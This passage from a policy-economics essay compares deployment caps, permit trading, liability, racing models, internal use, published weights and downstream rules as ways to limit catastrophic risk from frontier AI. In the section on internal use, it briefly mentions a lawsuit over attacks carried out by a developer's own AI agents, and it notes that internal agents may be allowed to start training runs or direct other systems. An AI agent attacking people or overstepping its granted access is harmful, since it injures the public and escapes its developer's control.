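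Liability can stay in place even if regulation comes first. Shavell observes that most risky activities are subject to both. He tentatively suggests that this reflects good policy, though he allows that interest groups also shape it. For the everyday harms of AI, where developers can pay and victims can often identify the cause, liability would still give developers a reason to do safety work that no test covers.

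## Rival developers, other countries and uses a cap does not reach

The caps, standards and damages compared so far apply to a single developer, so a customer it turns away goes without the model. If rivals offer similar models, the customer can use one of those. Suppose one developer in the running example has carried out the safety programme and serves the whole market, and welfare is 12. The regulator then caps this developer at 0.7, and the other 0.3 of use moves to a rival that skipped the programme. Customers get the same benefit, but expected harm rises from 30 to 51 and welfare falls to −9.

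Giving each developer its own cap limits total scale only until more developers enter. Caps of 0.35 hold two developers to a total of 0.7, but if a third enters with the same cap, the total can return to 1. To prevent this, the regulator has to lower every cap each time a company enters, or set one total and divide it among the developers.

### Dividing a total cap

Suppose three developers serve 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the market, and competition has driven the price to zero. The regulator then sets a total cap of 0.7. The price rises to 30, because that is what the last customer served is willing to pay, so the right to serve the whole 0.7 is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21.

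| Way of dividing the cap | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer | Who receives the 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | Developers, 7 each |
| Shares by past use | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.07 | Developers, 12.6, 6.3 and 2.1 |
| Auction | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | The government |

Equal shares help small companies, but they force a large one to drop most of its customers and reward a company for splitting itself in two. Shares based on past use disrupt fewer customers, but they reward developers for expanding before the cap starts, unless the regulator bases them on a period before it announced the plan. An auction avoids both problems and raises as much revenue as a tax of 30 per unit.

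Any of these divisions can be combined with trading, which lets a developer with few customers sell its allowances to one with many. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose such a system for the computing power companies use to serve customers, but not for training. Companies would receive free allowances each year, which they could use, sell or save, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding them. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because a company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to cut back its service, and they reject auctions because companies might move abroad to avoid the cost.

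Their aim is to reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete, and they don't try to prevent a catastrophe. In their model, a company that pays *a* for each computing operation performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) of them, where *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves results. If each operation also uses up an allowance worth *b*, the number falls to

(k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

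When *k* is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computing itself, the company computes 29% less. Giving it more free allowances makes it richer but doesn't change how much it computes, because every operation still uses an allowance it could have sold.

That result holds only if the free allowance is fixed in advance. Under the proposed rule, a company's allowance is its computing output multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation and an adjustment factor. A company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough to continue as before. If the benchmark and the company's energy use per operation both fall by 10%, it can still perform the same number of operations. If its recorded output grows, so does its next allowance. The rule can therefore make computing cleaner without limiting how much AI companies deploy, so a regulator worried about catastrophe would first have to set a fixed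 total.

#### Permits and unsafe bidders

Trading moves permits to whoever can earn most from them, and under strict liability this may be the developer least able to pay for a disaster. A developer that can pay the full 5,000 for a disaster and has carried out the safety programme expects to pay 30 in liability for each unit of scale, while a careless developer with assets of 100 expects to pay only 2. The careless developer can therefore bid 28 more for each unit, and if it wins all the permits, welfare is −24.5 instead of 16.5.

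The regulator could let only developers with verified safety measures bid. Or it could count permits in expected harm, so that a developer without the programme needs 3.3 permits for every one a careful developer needs. At a price of 30 per permit, the careless developer would pay 100 per unit, which equals the harm it does. Both remedies require the same inspections as a conditional cap.

#### Whether caps protect incumbents

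Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that critics of government intervention in AI have warned it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The example supports this warning, since three competing developers earn nothing from customers before the cap and 21 after it, as if they had formed a cartel. If permits are given out free, based on past use, a newcomer has to buy them from rivals that may refuse to sell.

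Auctioning permits means no developer gets them for free, and having them expire after a year or two gives newcomers regular chances to bid. Paperwork costs are a smaller concern at the frontier. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies spend up to about $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, excluding certification. That amount matters to a start-up but is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

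Safety is also an argument for having few developers, and incumbents could exploit it. If three developers each spend 8 on their own safety programme, welfare at a scale of 0.7 is 0.5, compared with 16.5 for one developer. Sharing safety research would weaken this argument, because newcomers could protect their models without repeating the work.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

Developers may not need a regulator to slow them down if a disaster would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. While the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. The risk stays the same or rises as that AI moves further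 ahead.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms ignore harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the first cutoff, the firms can't sustain a slowdown, because each would gain by racing even if the other never did. Above it, both would earn more if they both kept pace with safety. Between the two cutoffs, keeping pace is stable, but so is racing, because a firm that slows down alone loses its lead. Above the second cutoff, a firm that leads at the edge of safety gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

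Racing is harder to prevent when firms can hide their progress. If a firm's newest model stays secret for a time *L*, the firm can gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds. The table applies the formulas with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Effective hazard | Stable patterns if progress is visible at once | Longest secrecy that still permits pacing |
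|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | Any |

Racing also remains possible in the last row if there is any period of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who report on unreleased models. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. A firm that is already far ahead of safety knowledge may race anyway, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

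Under the model, government would have different jobs at different levels of danger. Between the cutoffs, it may only need to bring the firms together and make their progress visible, since neither wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. Below the first cutoff, someone has to enforce the limit. This range includes disasters that would be terrible for the public but that the firms would survive. Liability can help there by making the firms share the loss, but it adds little when a disaster would destroy a firm anyway.

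#### What drives the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why rivals would race when they share the danger. Three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Finishing earlier makes a developer more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The scenario again starts from 18 months of full-speed development and a 75% probability of catastrophe.

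Each developer counts only a third of the danger its research creates for the group, but gets the full benefit of a better chance at the prize. Gan removes these two distortions one at a time and compares the results with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three developers. The common rule maximises the developers' joint value, which excludes losses to the public. The table adds the 37-month figure, which follows from Gan's formula.

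| Situation | Share of computing for research | Months of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research creates for the group | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

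The second row is close to what full liability between the developers would achieve. It more than halves the danger but leaves developers with most of their reason to finish first. If developers do race this fast despite this much danger, the shared hazard alone can't explain it. But these figures don't show that real developers race because of a prize, since Gan chose the effect of a head start so that the three rivals would spend 50% on research.

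In this model, if every developer must spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the rivals raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. A developer that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

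A deployment cap could slow the race indirectly by making the prize smaller. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times what a developer would have without winning it. If a lasting cap removed two-thirds of the prize and left the losers' value unchanged, the formulas give a research share of about 8% and a 49% probability of catastrophe. A cap that reduced everyone's value in proportion would not slow the race. To discourage racing, a cap has to restrict the winner in particular, as a limit on each company's market share would.

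The probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of rival developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Limiting their number conflicts with keeping the market open to newcomers, although a common rule on research would greatly reduce this conflict.

### Use inside the company

A cap on customers does not limit a developer's own use of its models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this use can be riskier than sales. Developers often give their researchers versions that comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. In the running example, if internal use equals 0.1 of full scale and the safety programme does not protect it, it adds 10 to expected harm, almost half as much as all customers add under a cap of 0.7.

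Kwon and Casper compared three laws and one US bill as they stood in January 2026. None of the provisions they describe limits how much a developer may use its own model.

| Law or bill | Whether it covers internal use | What the authorities learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, except for systems made and used only for scientific research | Detailed reports when a model goes on the market, mainly a general safety plan for internal systems |
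| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill | Enforcement begins only with outside release | Code and weights on request, if officials know which company to ask |

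Two of the gaps Kwon and Casper describe would also weaken a cap. Internal systems change continuously, so there are no release dates at which a regulator could renew a permit. Outsiders also see no customer complaints, independent tests or press reports that would reveal heavy use. A regulator could extend the cap to all computing that runs finished models, whoever benefits from it, but would then have to decide whether an AI agent that designs the next model counts as use of the old model or as part of training the new one. They point out that nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and such a rule may require the same.

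In principle, liability can cover a developer's internal use of a model, which a deployment cap does not. The duty of care in US negligence law covers development as well as release, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns attacks by the company's own agents. Product liability is less certain to apply when a developer has never supplied the model to anyone. Victims also depend heavily on the developer's records, because no customer can testify about what the model did. If the harm exceeds the developer's assets, the developer cannot pay for all of it, whether the model was used internally or sold.

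### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a cap on the developer's own servers no longer limits the model's use. A regulator could still measure computing at large cloud providers, but not on privately owned machines. Before publication, the regulator effectively has to choose between allowing only the developer's capped service and allowing almost unlimited use.

According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), what society gains by withholding a model's weights depends on how soon each group could get a similar model by stealing one, copying a hosted model's answers or using a foreign release. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate *λ* per year, the probability that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). That is also the fraction of the model's full usefulness that publication would add for the group at that date.

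In Commey's illustrative case, well-funded attackers need an average of 1.05 years and defenders need an average of 1.43. Casual criminals are assumed here to have no other source.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Share of the model's usefulness that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders, such as software maintainers | 50% | 50% |
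| Casual criminals | About 0 | About 100% |

In this case, withholding the model delays defenders more than the strongest attackers, but it delays casual criminals most. Whether publishing it is better overall depends on how much harm each group would do or prevent, and on how much it matters that published weights cannot be recalled. Safeguards in a published model can still help, because casual criminals may not know how to remove them.

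With Commey's starting values, the best policy gives selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. Immediate publication with safeguards is only slightly worse, followed by permanent control and then publication with few safeguards. This ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Permanent control is best in 18% of the 2,048 combinations tested, but that share ranges from 8% to 32% when Commey narrows or widens the range of assumptions. The calculation is more useful as a list of what a regulator should measure than as a case for or against publication.

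Gan finds that if all developers published their capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep much of their research secret, and what they do publish helps foreign rivals. Gan's result doesn't account for criminals who misuse the published research.

Liability still applies after a developer publishes a model, when a cap on the developer no longer works, but it can encourage either too much publishing or too little. Attacks are hard to trace, which makes publishing too attractive because the developer may not have to pay for the harm. When victims can trace an attack, the developer pays for it but receives nothing for the attacks that defenders used the model to prevent. A developer that expected to pay in full might therefore withhold a model that would have made society safer. In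 the EU, the exemption for non-commercial open-source software narrows liability further.

### Service from abroad

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts that a few weeks after the US government's order against Anthropic in June, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights. This illustrates that one country's limit may achieve little if customers can use a foreign model instead.

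In the earlier example, a cap of 0.7 sends customers from a careful developer to a careless one. If the careless developer is abroad and the country that sets the cap would suffer a quarter of the harm from any catastrophe, the cap makes that country worse off. Its developer loses revenue worth 4.5, even if it charges each customer the most that customer will pay. The country's expected harm also rises from 7.5 to 12.75, because a catastrophe abroad can cross the border.

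The country can reduce this problem by capping use within its borders, whichever company supplies the model. Companies then gain no advantage from moving their headquarters abroad, a move Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage". To enforce the cap, the country must block or fine foreign services that exceed it, and some users will get around the block. The cap also doesn't limit how much customers in other countries use a dangerous model.

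A court can order a foreign developer to pay, but may be able to collect only from assets it can reach. A company worth 5,000 that holds 100 in the victims' country may behave there as if it were worth only 100. The country could require local insurance or a deposit before allowing the service. That requirement gives the country no leverage over a developer with no customers or property there, even if someone uses the developer's model to attack the country.

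The remaining option for those developers is an agreement between governments. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, both governments could keep to a slower pace without a higher authority to enforce it, provided that each considers the danger serious and can quickly detect the other's progress. Governments probably care more than companies about harm to the public, which would make a slowdown easier to sustain, but they may also value a military lead, which would make it harder. Gan's model includes only domestic developers. If foreign rivals respond as domestic ones do, a rule that binds only one country's developers would work like one developer slowing down alone, and would give only part of the protection of a shared rule.

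### Rules that bind only downstream firms

A government that can't easily control a model's developer may instead regulate the local companies that build products on the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can make the products less safe. In the paper's economic model, a general-purpose developer first brings an AI model to some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest case, the two firms share revenue equal to the final product's level of safety.

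The table works through their numerical example, assuming the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. The regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the firms already achieve.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
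| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Under the weak rule, the developer can stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. The specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even. The loss of safety is small in this example but can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, and one just above 0.375 lowers the product's safety by a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce safety, because it requires the product to be safer than it was without the rule.

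In the last column, both firms earn more than without regulation. Each benefits from the other's safety work but can't trust the other's promise to do it. The two minimums make those promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a requirement on downstream products never lowers the provider's safety investment. The effect that Laufer and colleagues find depends on the specialist being able to replace the developer's work, which it often can for ordinary errors. A company that makes software for summarising doctors' notes, an example from the Fast Company Middle East article, can test the summaries and have people review them. But it can't easily find weaknesses hidden in the underlying model, and it is unlikely to be able to remove a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

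Neither model includes harm to outsiders, so neither can be used to decide how strict the rules should be, but both help decide whom the rules should bind. For catastrophic risks, the main duty should fall on the frontier developer, which controls the training and the weights and sees use across all its customers. Specialists should be responsible for the risks they add or can realistically check. If a government can regulate only the specialists, it should set their minimum safety level clearly above what products already have, or require them to buy only from developers that meet a separate standard for developers.
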